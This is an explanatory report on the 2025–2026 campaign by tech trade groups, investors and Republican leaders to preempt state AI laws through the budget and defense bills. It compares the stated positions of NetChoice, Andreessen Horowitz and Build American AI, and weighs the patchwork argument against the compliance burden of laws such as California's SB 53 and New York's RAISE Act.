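# Tech industry and investor lobbying for federal preemption of state AI laws through the 2025 defense bill

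## Federal preemption, state AI laws and the defense bill

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In 2025, technology trade groups, AI companies and venture investors pressed it to preempt state AI laws, and Republican leaders tried twice to do so. The first attempt, through that year's tax and budget bill, failed in the Senate on July 1. The second, in November and December, also failed. It used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so the dispute was about both whether states should lose the power to regulate AI and whether any federal rule would replace theirs.

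### Preemption, moratorium, floor and ceiling

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". According to the Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2019), Congress can preempt expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some matter, or courts can infer preemption from a statute's structure and purpose. Courts tend to infer it narrowly. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, gives the example of the Atomic Energy Act, which judges read as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of reactors, though they left many other state laws on nuclear plants in place.

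A moratorium here is a ban, for a set period, on states enforcing AI laws. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the idea, published *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), which distinguishes a moratorium from preemption. In the paper's terms, preemption replaces a state statute with a federal one, while a moratorium pauses the state's authority without nullifying its laws or requiring a federal standard. The two overlap because a federal ban on enforcement also gets its force from the Supremacy Clause, and Alvarez grants that the 2025 moratorium would have worked like broad preemption while it lasted.

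Federal preemption can set a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states adopt stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. A ceiling forbids states to go further. Federal law on medical devices comes close to a pure ceiling, since it bars states from imposing requirements that differ from the federal ones.

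Suppose a state requires every company that sells AI software for screening job applicants to test it for bias each year, publish the results, and give rejected applicants a human review. Congress then passes a law that requires only one bias test every three years. If the federal law is a floor, the whole state law stays in force because it exceeds the federal minimum. If it is a ceiling, the state can no longer require yearly tests, publication or human review, and the company must run only one test every three years. Under a moratorium with no federal rule, the state law stays on the books but the state cannot enforce it, so nobody can make the company test its software during the ban. In June 2025, the Senate tried a conditional moratorium, under which a state would have to stop enforcing its law only if it accepted a federal grant.

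### Why the defense bill

The NDAA authorizes programs, which later spending bills fund. The act for fiscal year 2025 ran to 794 pages and marked the 64th consecutive year with a defense authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The NDAA is known as a must-pass bill because Congress is expected to enact it whatever else it contains. Lawmakers therefore often add seemingly unrelated legislation to it, as StateScoop noted when the AI proposal surfaced. A senator who dislikes one such provision has to weigh it against everything else in the package.

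The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write a defense bill, and each chamber amends and passes its own. Because both chambers must pass identical language, the two versions then have to be merged. Traditionally, a conference committee, a formal panel of members from both chambers, does this. The committee must hold at least one public meeting. Senate rules require any new material in its report to be reasonably related to what the chambers sent it, and the report must normally be public for 48 hours before the Senate votes.

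Congress now mostly avoids conference committees. Instead, one chamber sends the other a negotiated text as an amendment. None of those three rules applies to this procedure, and the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments Between the Houses* (2026) adds that nobody even formally identifies the negotiators. The fiscal 2026 bill took this route. The House passed its version in September 2025 and the Senate passed its own in October. Neither contained AI preemption, according to MacKenzie in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Leaders of the two committees then negotiated a compromise and released it on December 8 as a House amendment to an unrelated Senate bill. The House voted on it two days later, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) records. No rule on the scope of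 their work would have stopped the negotiators from adding a ban on state AI laws, although neither chamber had ever voted on such a ban as part of the defense bill.

Preemption would still have needed 60 votes in the Senate. Senators can debate most bills without limit, and ending debate over opposition takes a cloture vote of three-fifths of the chamber. Republicans were seven short of that in late 2025, so they needed seven Democrats, as Bullock pointed out. Putting preemption in the NDAA kept the same threshold, but Democrats would have had to hold up the defense bill to block it, whereas they could have just voted no on a separate AI bill.

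The first attempt used budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills that requires fewer votes in the Senate. The law caps Senate debate on these bills at 20 hours, so cloture is unnecessary and a simple majority can pass them, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. However, the Byrd Rule bars provisions whose effect on federal money is "merely incidental" to their other effects. Any senator can object to such a provision, and if the presiding officer agrees, overturning the ruling takes 60 votes, according to LawAI, the research institute where Bullock works. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, vets the text beforehand.

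### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

The first text, *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), was a short House Energy and Commerce Committee draft dated May 11, 2025. It proposed giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with AI. The next subsection would bar states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term covered a good deal of ordinary software, because it included any computation derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision.

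Before the floor vote, House Republicans limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. The House passed the budget bill containing the ban on May 22 by 215 to 214. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed at the time that most of the attention went to taxes and spending.

The ban's scope was already in dispute. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who backed it, said states could still apply consumer protection laws that do not single out AI. The House-passed wording, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces, gives him less support than he suggested. It mentions "generally applicable" laws, but in a list of three tests joined by "and", the first of which requires that a law's primary purpose and effect be to ease the use of AI. Read literally,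 an ordinary job-discrimination statute fails that test, so a state would have had to argue that the statute does not regulate AI in the first place. The state could not have argued this about the invented hiring law above, so it could not have enforced that law.

On June 9 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's main business lobby, sent the Senate's two party leaders a coalition letter that "strongly" supported the ten-year version. Six national associations signed, including groups from the meat and independent oil industries, as did well over a hundred state and local chambers of commerce. No AI developer signed, but according to Alvarez, large technology companies and their trade groups also lobbied for the measure. The signers cited more than 1,000 AI bills that state and local lawmakers had introduced that year. They argued that even states that passed no AI laws would lose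 products, because companies would build one national version to satisfy the states that did, and that small businesses would have the most trouble keeping up with conflicting rules.

The letter praised the clarity of "a predictable and consistent national standard", but the measure it endorsed did not include one. The signers wanted the moratorium first so that Congress would have time to consider federal rules and adopt them "as necessary".

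The Senate's Byrd Rule restricts provisions in reconciliation bills that don't affect the federal budget. A flat ban on state enforcement has no obvious budget effect, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made it a condition of federal funding. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for internet access to which the bill would add $500 million. According to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), tying the restriction to spending helped it get past the parliamentarian, who cleared it on June 21. By then the text called the restriction a "temporary pause", though it would still last ten years.

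The two sides then disagreed over which money was at stake. Cruz's side said it was only the new $500 million. The Senate Commerce Committee majority's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, called the pause "voluntary" because a state that declined the new funds had no obligations. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios (2025) that the text let the administration rescind existing broadband grants and restart them only for states that agreed to the pause. Spread evenly over fifty states, the new money comes to about $10 million each and the full program to about $850 million, a sum few governors could refuse. The parliamentarian reopened her review and decided on June 27 that the conditions could attach only to the $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

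Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected to the pause since May, in part because her state had a law protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. On June 29 she announced a deal with Cruz. It would shorten the pause to five years and exempt state laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name or likeness, as The Hill reported in *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. But even these laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

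*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from supporters at the free-market R Street Institute, treated the new exemptions as examples of generally applicable laws that the pause had never covered. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, thought the "undue burden" qualifier negated them. She argued in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* that parents, school districts and states suing social media companies would first have to prove that the law they relied on was not an undue burden. The wording does let companies argue that a law is an undue burden, and nobody could have known how courts would treat that defense.

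The deal lasted about a day. Blackburn withdrew on the night of June 30, citing "problems with the language," while Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said the agreement would have passed easily, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). Cruz then pulled the compromise amendment, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. The five-year version therefore never became part of the bill, and senators voted on the ten-year one, as Cantwell's announcement, Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, confirms. Early on July 1 they struck it 99 to 1, with Cruz voting to remove his own provision and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The rest of the bill passed 51 to 50,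 and President Trump signed it on July 4.

Opponents of preemption have cited the 99–1 vote ever since, but it probably overstates their strength. Once the compromise had collapsed and the provision was certain to fail, senators had little to gain by defending it. Alvarez, who opposed the provision, wrote that it failed because of how its sponsors had drafted it to fit the reconciliation rules, not because nearly every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws. The opposition outside the Senate is better evidence of how unpopular the measure was. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reported that 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed it. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said his side would keep working toward preemption.

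### A provision without a public text

Guthrie's colleagues returned to preemption in November, with the defense bill, but this time no text was public. MacKenzie complained that House leaders had released neither the language nor an outline of its scope or length. Bullock, writing on November 24, could only guess that it would resemble the summer's moratorium. On December 2, *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) still described the precise wording as unknown. Two days later, when preemption was already out of the defense bill, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that it was not clear what the text would have been.

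Some accounts were more definite. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) described a measure to block state AI laws for a decade. That matches the House moratorium of May, but no text public at the time could confirm it for the defense bill. The Congressional Research Service's February 2026 history of the bill mentions no draft, though one may have been published elsewhere since. Until a draft can be compared with the press accounts, any statement about how long the NDAA provision would have lasted, which state laws it would have spared, or whether it included a federal standard rests on reporting about private negotiations.

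## What each group wanted from a single federal standard

No text of the NDAA provision is public, so the best evidence of what the preemption campaign wanted is its members' on-the-record statements. Most of them asked for a national framework or a single federal standard, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI first and settle on federal rules later. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, eventually published a list of duties for Congress to impose on AI companies. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wanted a national standard, but she told Semafor in December 2025 that it should be a floor, whereas the industry wanted a ceiling.

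### NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress

NetChoice is a trade association of internet companies. Its members include Google, Amazon, TikTok, X and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. In May 2025, NetChoice applauded the House committee that had advanced the ten-year moratorium in *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation*. It also wanted a federal law eventually, and pointed Congress to the previous year's report by the House AI Task Force as the model. It wanted restrictions on criminals who abuse AI tools, but proposed no new duties for the companies that make the tools.

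Patrick Hedger, the group's policy director, went into more detail in *Comment for the Record* (Hedger, 2025), an October 27 filing with the White House science office. He endorsed a "consistent, light-touch national framework", but he mostly asked the government to withdraw existing measures. He wanted it to rescind and revise the voluntary safety commitments AI companies had made under President Biden, and to withdraw the Labor Department's principles on AI at work, because civil rights and labor laws already covered much of the same ground.

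One of Hedger's proposals was for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to rewrite its voluntary guide to managing AI risks to fit the administration's approach. This would have affected state laws without any action by Congress, because some of them refer to the guide. Colorado's AI law, for example, gave companies that followed it a defense against enforcement. Hedger offered the proposal as a stopgap in the absence of a moratorium.

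On December 11, after preemption was dropped from the defense bill, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. NetChoice welcomed the order in *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork* and looked forward to "nationwide standards and a clear rulebook" from Congress. No NetChoice statement found so far, including this one, mentions the defense bill, so the evidence shows only that the group backed preemption in general.

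By 2026 NetChoice was willing to consider a federal law that imposed real duties. In June, Representative Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans and reports and submit to audits by licensed outside firms. Each violation could cost them $1 million (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). NetChoice called the draft "a great start," which was some movement from its position in May 2025. But it objected to data-sharing requirements that it thought could expose trade secrets, and to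 the audits, which are the main way the draft would check that companies keep their safety promises.

Although NetChoice praised existing state law, it opposed new state rules on how companies use AI, not only on how developers build models. In March 2026 NetChoice (2026) urged Connecticut legislators to oppose SB 5, a bill with rules on AI hiring tools and on "AI companions", chatbots that act as a friend or confidant. It argued that the state's consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws already applied to AI, and that the bill's limits on what companions could say to minors violated the First Amendment. In July NetChoice (2026) told the Federal Trade Commission that agency guidance could not displace state law, and asked it to recommend that Congress preempt state law by statute.

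The Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as a center-left tech industry association, has some of the same members. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) lists Google, Amazon, Apple and Andreessen Horowitz among them. Kouri Marshall, the group's director of state government relations, said in that August article that lawmakers "should be inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state". Marshall was criticizing state bills, and the remark doesn't show what federal rule, if any, the group wanted, so it can't be used to judge whether the group changed its position in 2026. No statement from the Chamber of Progress that names the NDAA has surfaced.

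Bloomberg Government also reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, but this gives little indication of what they would have accepted from the federal government instead.

### Andreessen Horowitz and the line between development and use

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) manages funds with stakes in many AI developers, as it disclosed in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025). It says it speaks for "Little Tech", its name for startups and small technology companies. Its main proposal is for Congress to regulate how developers build models and for states to police harmful uses.

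Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at the firm, set out this division on February 4, 2025, three months before the House moratorium. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025) proposed that Congress take charge of laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models, and of liability for the content they produce. States would enforce their existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights, antitrust and crime. They would also keep authority over areas such as insurance, and could run "sandboxes", in which companies test products under temporarily modified rules.

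Perault also raised the possibility of a moratorium, which would give policymakers time to gather evidence before states regulated. The firm later belonged to a coalition that asked senators for one, as American Innovators Network's *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* shows. So the firm was prepared to stop states from regulating before Congress had agreed on a replacement for their laws.

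In December 2025, a16z published a nine-part plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. Four parts concern worker training, infrastructure, research and government services. The other five cover law enforcement, national security, children, transparency and the division of power with the states, and in these the firm asked for some rules.

The rules for children are the most demanding. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. For users aged 13 to 17, companies would have to offer parents controls over privacy, content and hours of use, and tell the minor that the chatbot is not a human or a licensed professional. These duties would apply only when the company knows that the user is a minor, so companies would have some reason to avoid learning users' ages. The roadmap would also require protocols on suicide and self-harm, with companies explaining how their products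 will refuse to help users harm themselves and how they will refer people in crisis to support.

On transparency the firm had seemed to be moving the other way. In April 2025 it attacked disclosure mandates as very expensive for startups and possibly unconstitutional, according to Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025), although it offered a proposal of its own at the same time. The roadmap accepts a mandate but keeps it small. Developers of the more powerful base models would publish a set of "AI model facts":

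- who built the model
- when it came out and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- the languages it supports
- its license or terms of service

A customer could use this list to choose between products, but would learn almost nothing about whether a model is dangerous, because the list omits safety test results and the developer's plans for preventing serious harm. The roadmap deals with those risks separately, by suggesting that a federal office test models for national security capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control.

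The roadmap also leaves more power to the states than Perault's first version did. It would let states apply their criminal and civil laws to harmful uses of AI, and it lists children's safety and mental health among the areas they would keep. Congress would still lead on model development, but the roadmap drops the word "performance" from Congress's responsibilities.

The White House adopted a similar division in its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, which would stop states from regulating "AI development". Lawfare read that phrase as probably meaning the process of creating models. Perault welcomed the emphasis in *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a conversation with his colleague Collin McCune that the firm published. He said the firm's view was "not exactly in line with the moratorium", because the moratorium would have spared only laws that did not single out AI,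 whereas the firm would also accept a state fraud law written specifically for AI. McCune still thought the moratorium had been the right thing to do, even if it could only have been a temporary reprieve.

The two also opposed safety frameworks like the one in California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to follow them. They opposed licensing too, a term they used broadly to include any rule that a model must reach a certain test score before release. They had much the same objection to voluntary certification that earns a company some protection from lawsuits. They feared that large companies would shape the tests and find them easier to pass. The later Obernolte–Trahan draft includes much of what they opposed, such as published safety plans and licensed auditors. Between February 2025 and spring 2026, the firm made its proposals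 more detailed and left more to the states, but it still opposed heavy regulation of model development by anyone.

### Build American AI and the case for existing law

Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, supported preemption even without new federal consumer protections for AI. Its director, Nathan Leamer, confirmed this in a November 2025 TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana republished. He thought that existing law, such as fraud and product liability law, was enough, and that companies could move fast and courts would deal with any harm afterwards. According to the same article, the PAC's backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

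The case for this approach is reasonable. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and a court judging an injury after the fact does not have to guess which risks will prove real. Companies also avoid paperwork about dangers that never appear. But the approach is weaker when the harm is a death, which no damages award can undo. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored a law requiring large AI labs to have safety plans, argued in the same article that the market often gives companies poor short-term incentives to invest in safety. The threat of a lawsuit improves those incentives only if victims can trace the harm to a product and afford to sue.

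Leamer's position also depended on how Congress worded the preemption. He needed a bill that blocked new AI laws but clearly preserved existing laws, including product liability, which is mostly state law in the United States. A bill that stopped states from applying product liability to AI would have removed one of the two remedies he relied on, and it was unclear whether the House moratorium's exemption for ordinary laws would have prevented that.

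His language soon became more ambitious. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) reported that he spoke of public demand for a "uniform national approach" in the same week as the TechCrunch article. On December 4 he told Semafor that Congress must pass a "national regulatory framework". By April 2026 he was telling The Daily Signal that the group's mission was to help Congress adopt a "comprehensive national AI framework".

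None of these statements names a duty the framework should place on AI companies. In January 2026 Leamer also signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter that asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws and develop the national framework in the meantime. The letter said existing laws would continue to apply. NetChoice also signed it, while Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber of Progress did not. Leamer now endorsed a federal framework but still wanted preemption first, so his position had changed mostly in wording since November. His group asked less of Congress than Andreessen Horowitz did, although the firm helped fund the super PAC behind his group.

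### A hard case for the division

Suppose a state requires companies that offer chatbots to prevent them from explaining methods of suicide and to make them direct people in crisis to a hotline. A company could comply without changing the underlying model, by screening messages, blocking dangerous replies and displaying the hotline's number. It could also train the model to respond differently. The first approach looks like a matter of use and the second like a matter of development, even though the state requires the same result.

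Andreessen Horowitz's own documents imply different answers. Under the roadmap, the state could probably keep its rule, since the firm left mental health and children's safety to the states and wanted lawmakers to require suicide protocols anyway. Under Perault's February 2025 version, the state might lose it, because Congress would govern the "performance" of models, which surely includes how a chatbot answers a suicidal user.

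The Obernolte–Trahan draft would write this division into law by preempting state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model and exempting "post-deployment activities". Development includes any training or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) that a developer does before release. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain pork. The ban was directed at sellers, but in practice it controlled how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law did not allow states to do.

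By the same reasoning, a state's chatbot law could be preempted even if it is addressed to the companies that operate chatbots. Bullock thinks the draft might preempt state child safety laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, if companies could realistically comply only through training or fine-tuning. But the Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override California's chatbot laws, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports it, said in an announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office that it preserved states' ability to protect children. The ACLU warned that it could block anything from privacy rules to discrimination law. Bullock's reading seems the most careful of these, because it depends on what compliance would take. But it has no direct precedent, because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating".

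If Bullock is right, the suicide rule's survival would depend partly on the engineering it requires. A filter can catch a direct request for a method, but it will probably do worse with someone whose distress emerges over weeks of conversation. A state law that required only a filter and a hotline notice would likely survive. A more protective law that required the chatbot to respond well in the harder cases might force companies to retrain their models, and it would be less likely to survive.

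NetChoice instead distinguishes between the developer that trains a model and the deployer that builds a product on it. In its July 2026 filing, NetChoice described a startup that makes a customer service assistant. The startup chooses a model, tunes it and decides what the assistant will refuse to do, while the lab that trained the model may never learn that the product exists. This distinction is a sensible way to decide who should be responsible to the customer, but the draft bill could treat the startup's tuning as development. NetChoice's testimony in Connecticut also showed that it does not necessarily accept state regulation of deployment. Under Leamer's November position, there would be no special rule, and a bereaved family would have to sue.

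Congress could reduce the uncertainty by listing the kinds of state law that survive, including rules on suicide and self-harm. It could also preempt only laws that explicitly regulate development, which is how Bullock reads the "expressly regulates" wording in the federal law on spam email. Under that wording, the suicide rule would survive if it was addressed to chatbot operators. States could then influence how companies train their models by setting requirements for the finished product, which is a drawback for the industry.

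## The patchwork and China arguments

Supporters gave two main reasons for overriding state AI laws. The first, the patchwork argument, is that states have passed many differing AI laws, which Congress should replace with one national rule. Supporters said the burden is heaviest for startups because complying with each law costs a small company about as much as a large one. The second, the China-competition argument, is that state laws slow American developers enough to help China, which would make preemption a defense matter.

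### How many laws, and how different

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others cited more than 1,000 bills, but that figure counts proposals, most of which never become law. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, counted 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, of which states had enacted 136 by November 21 (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). The National Conference of State Legislatures, cited by Built In, found more than 100 laws in 38 states in the first half of the year.

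MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly. Of the 136 laws, 65 deal with deepfakes, 19 bind only government agencies, and 26 impose no duties on anyone, such as a Mississippi law about an AI study task force. The other 26 impose duties on private companies that develop or use AI. MultiState classes ten of those as rules for developers, including an Oregon law that bars software from using the title "nurse."

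During the NDAA fight, a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana gave a different figure, citing a recent, unnamed study which found that 69% of the year's state AI laws put no requirements on developers. The source was probably MultiState's newsletter, *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025), which gives the share as "110 of 136 or 69%". The percentage is an arithmetic error, because 110 of 136 is 81%, the number in MultiState's full report. Those 110 laws put no requirements on either developers or private companies that only use AI. By MultiState's sorting, 126 of the 136 laws, or about 93%, put none on developers.

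Other counts had similar results. Hayden (2026) reviewed 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, and found that 33, in 12 states, regulated developers or companies using AI. In *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, checked the bills behind the 1,000 figure and judged that about 40% were not really about AI and about 90% of the rest set no specific requirements for developers. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

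However, even a few laws can cause problems if they conflict. According to MultiState's summaries, Utah lets a startup offer a therapy chatbot if the company tells users that the chatbot isn't human and doesn't sell their health information. Illinois requires anyone who offers therapy to be a licensed professional, even when the therapy comes from an AI system online. The startup couldn't make its Utah chatbot legal in Illinois, so it would have to leave Illinois or build something else. StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns* describes research that found a milder version of this problem, in which states define chatbots inconsistently.

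Most of the differences are easier to handle, because a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere. California requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take a break every three hours, and a company can do the same in Ohio. Supporters of preemption object to this outcome because it lets legislators in California or Colorado set policy for people who never voted for them. That objection is fair, but it concerns who gets to decide, not the cost of following fifty different rules.

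### A ten-person startup and a frontier lab

The second premise is that complying with state laws burdens startups more than large companies. Perault pointed out that a large platform may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers, while some startups have no full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers off product development to adapt the product to a new state law. a16z added that startups can't easily keep a product out of particular states or pass the cost on to customers. If reviewing a new law costs $20,000 in legal fees, a company with billions in revenue won't notice, but twenty such laws would cost a ten-person startup $400,000. The reasoning is sound, but the size of the burden depends on how many of the laws apply to the startup.

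A ten-person startup might sell a tool for ranking job applicants, built on a model licensed from a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most advanced models. The lab has billions in revenue. Four state laws that came up constantly in the preemption debate apply very differently to the two companies.

**California's SB 53** has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it doesn't apply to the startup. The lab must publish a report with each model that gives its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). These disclosures are close to the "AI model facts" that Andreessen Horowitz later proposed as a federal rule. Because the lab earns more than $500 million a year, it must also publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes. The law defines these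 as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The lab generally has 15 days to report a serious incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

**New York's RAISE Act** applies from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the final version of March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The startup again has no obligations. The lab faces the same $500 million threshold and much the same duties as in California, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It has 72 hours to report an incident in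 New York and 15 days in California, so meeting the first deadline also meets the second. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger.

**Colorado's AI Act** never took effect. It would have required yearly impact assessments and made developers and users of "high-risk" systems take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which will apply from January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The replacement drops both requirements but keeps disclosure and recordkeeping duties for companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports.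 The new law covers the startup's tool. It also covers the lab if the lab builds or uses such a tool, for example to screen job applicants.

Lawyers disagree about whether Colorado's new law exempts small companies. Alston & Bird found no exemption for small businesses that use AI tools, while LawFuel reported one for employers with 40 or fewer staff and advised readers to check the final text. This matters to the startup's smaller customers, but probably not to the startup, which builds the tool. The startup has some protection because, according to Lowenstein Sandler, only the attorney general can enforce the law and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

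**Texas's TRAIGA** has applied since January 1, 2026. The enacted version mostly prohibits conduct, such as using AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. MultiState notes that a discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent to discriminate. Both companies must obey these bans, but a hiring startup that does not intend to discriminate would have little new to do.

So only Colorado's law gives the startup substantial new paperwork. The two frontier laws fall almost entirely on companies that can afford them. This is awkward for Andreessen Horowitz's plan, which separates AI development from use, because it would remove the frontier laws, which already exempt nearly all startups, and might leave much of Colorado's law in place, since that law concerns how companies use AI. Startups could still be affected indirectly. Policy staff at Engine, a group that represents startups,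 told S&P Global that the RAISE Act's requirements for the underlying models would make it harder for startups to build products. A lab could raise its prices or release a model later. But lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluations from the final version, which eases that concern somewhat.

The outlook was worse for companies in November 2025, when Congress was considering preemption. Colorado's original law was due to take effect the next June. The RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's signature in a harsher form, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Even Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had warned when he signed his state's law that it would "create a complex compliance regime" and had asked Congress to preempt it, according to R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*. Companies had reason to worry then about laws that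 states have since softened. But states have kept legislating, enacting 109 more AI laws by July 1, 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump’s push to stop patchwork*.

### What compliance costs

Perault's essay gives no figure for the cost of compliance, but Hedger's October 2025 filing for NetChoice cites a survey of European startups. They reported that 45% of their technology costs related to compliance, and nearly two-thirds said they were delaying AI plans because of regulatory uncertainty. The survey was conducted by Amazon Web Services, which sells computing to startups, and the research firm Strand Partners. The figures are the companies' own estimates, and they come from Europe, where the EU's AI Act already sets common rules. If those companies are struggling, the cause is more likely to be how much the rules demand than a patchwork of different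 rules, and a strict national rule in the United States could have the same effect.

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders drew the opposite lesson from Europe in the TechCrunch article. They argued that AI companies already comply with tougher EU rules, that most industries manage under differing state laws, and that the companies' real motive is to avoid accountability. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the first point. It found that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law.

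The objection is stronger against large labs than against startups. A lab that already assesses risks and reports incidents under EU rules can reuse most of that work in California, but a ten-person company that has never sold anything in Europe probably has no such work to reuse. Even if Schneier and Sanders are right about the motive, startups could still face real compliance costs.

### One rule or none

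Even if both premises are true and startups are struggling with many conflicting laws, the argument supports having Congress write one rule. The moratorium that NetChoice and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce endorsed in mid-2025 would have created uniformity by removing the state rules without replacing them. The patchwork argument covers only the laws' burden on companies, so it can't show that people would be better off without the protections. A moratorium would also have kept policymakers from gathering some of the evidence that Perault hoped they would collect during it, since nobody can measure how a law works while the state is forbidden to enforce it.

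Congress could help startups more directly with a milder remedy, either exempting small companies from state AI laws or overriding only the laws that conflict, such as those on therapy chatbots. It could do either without preempting SB 53.

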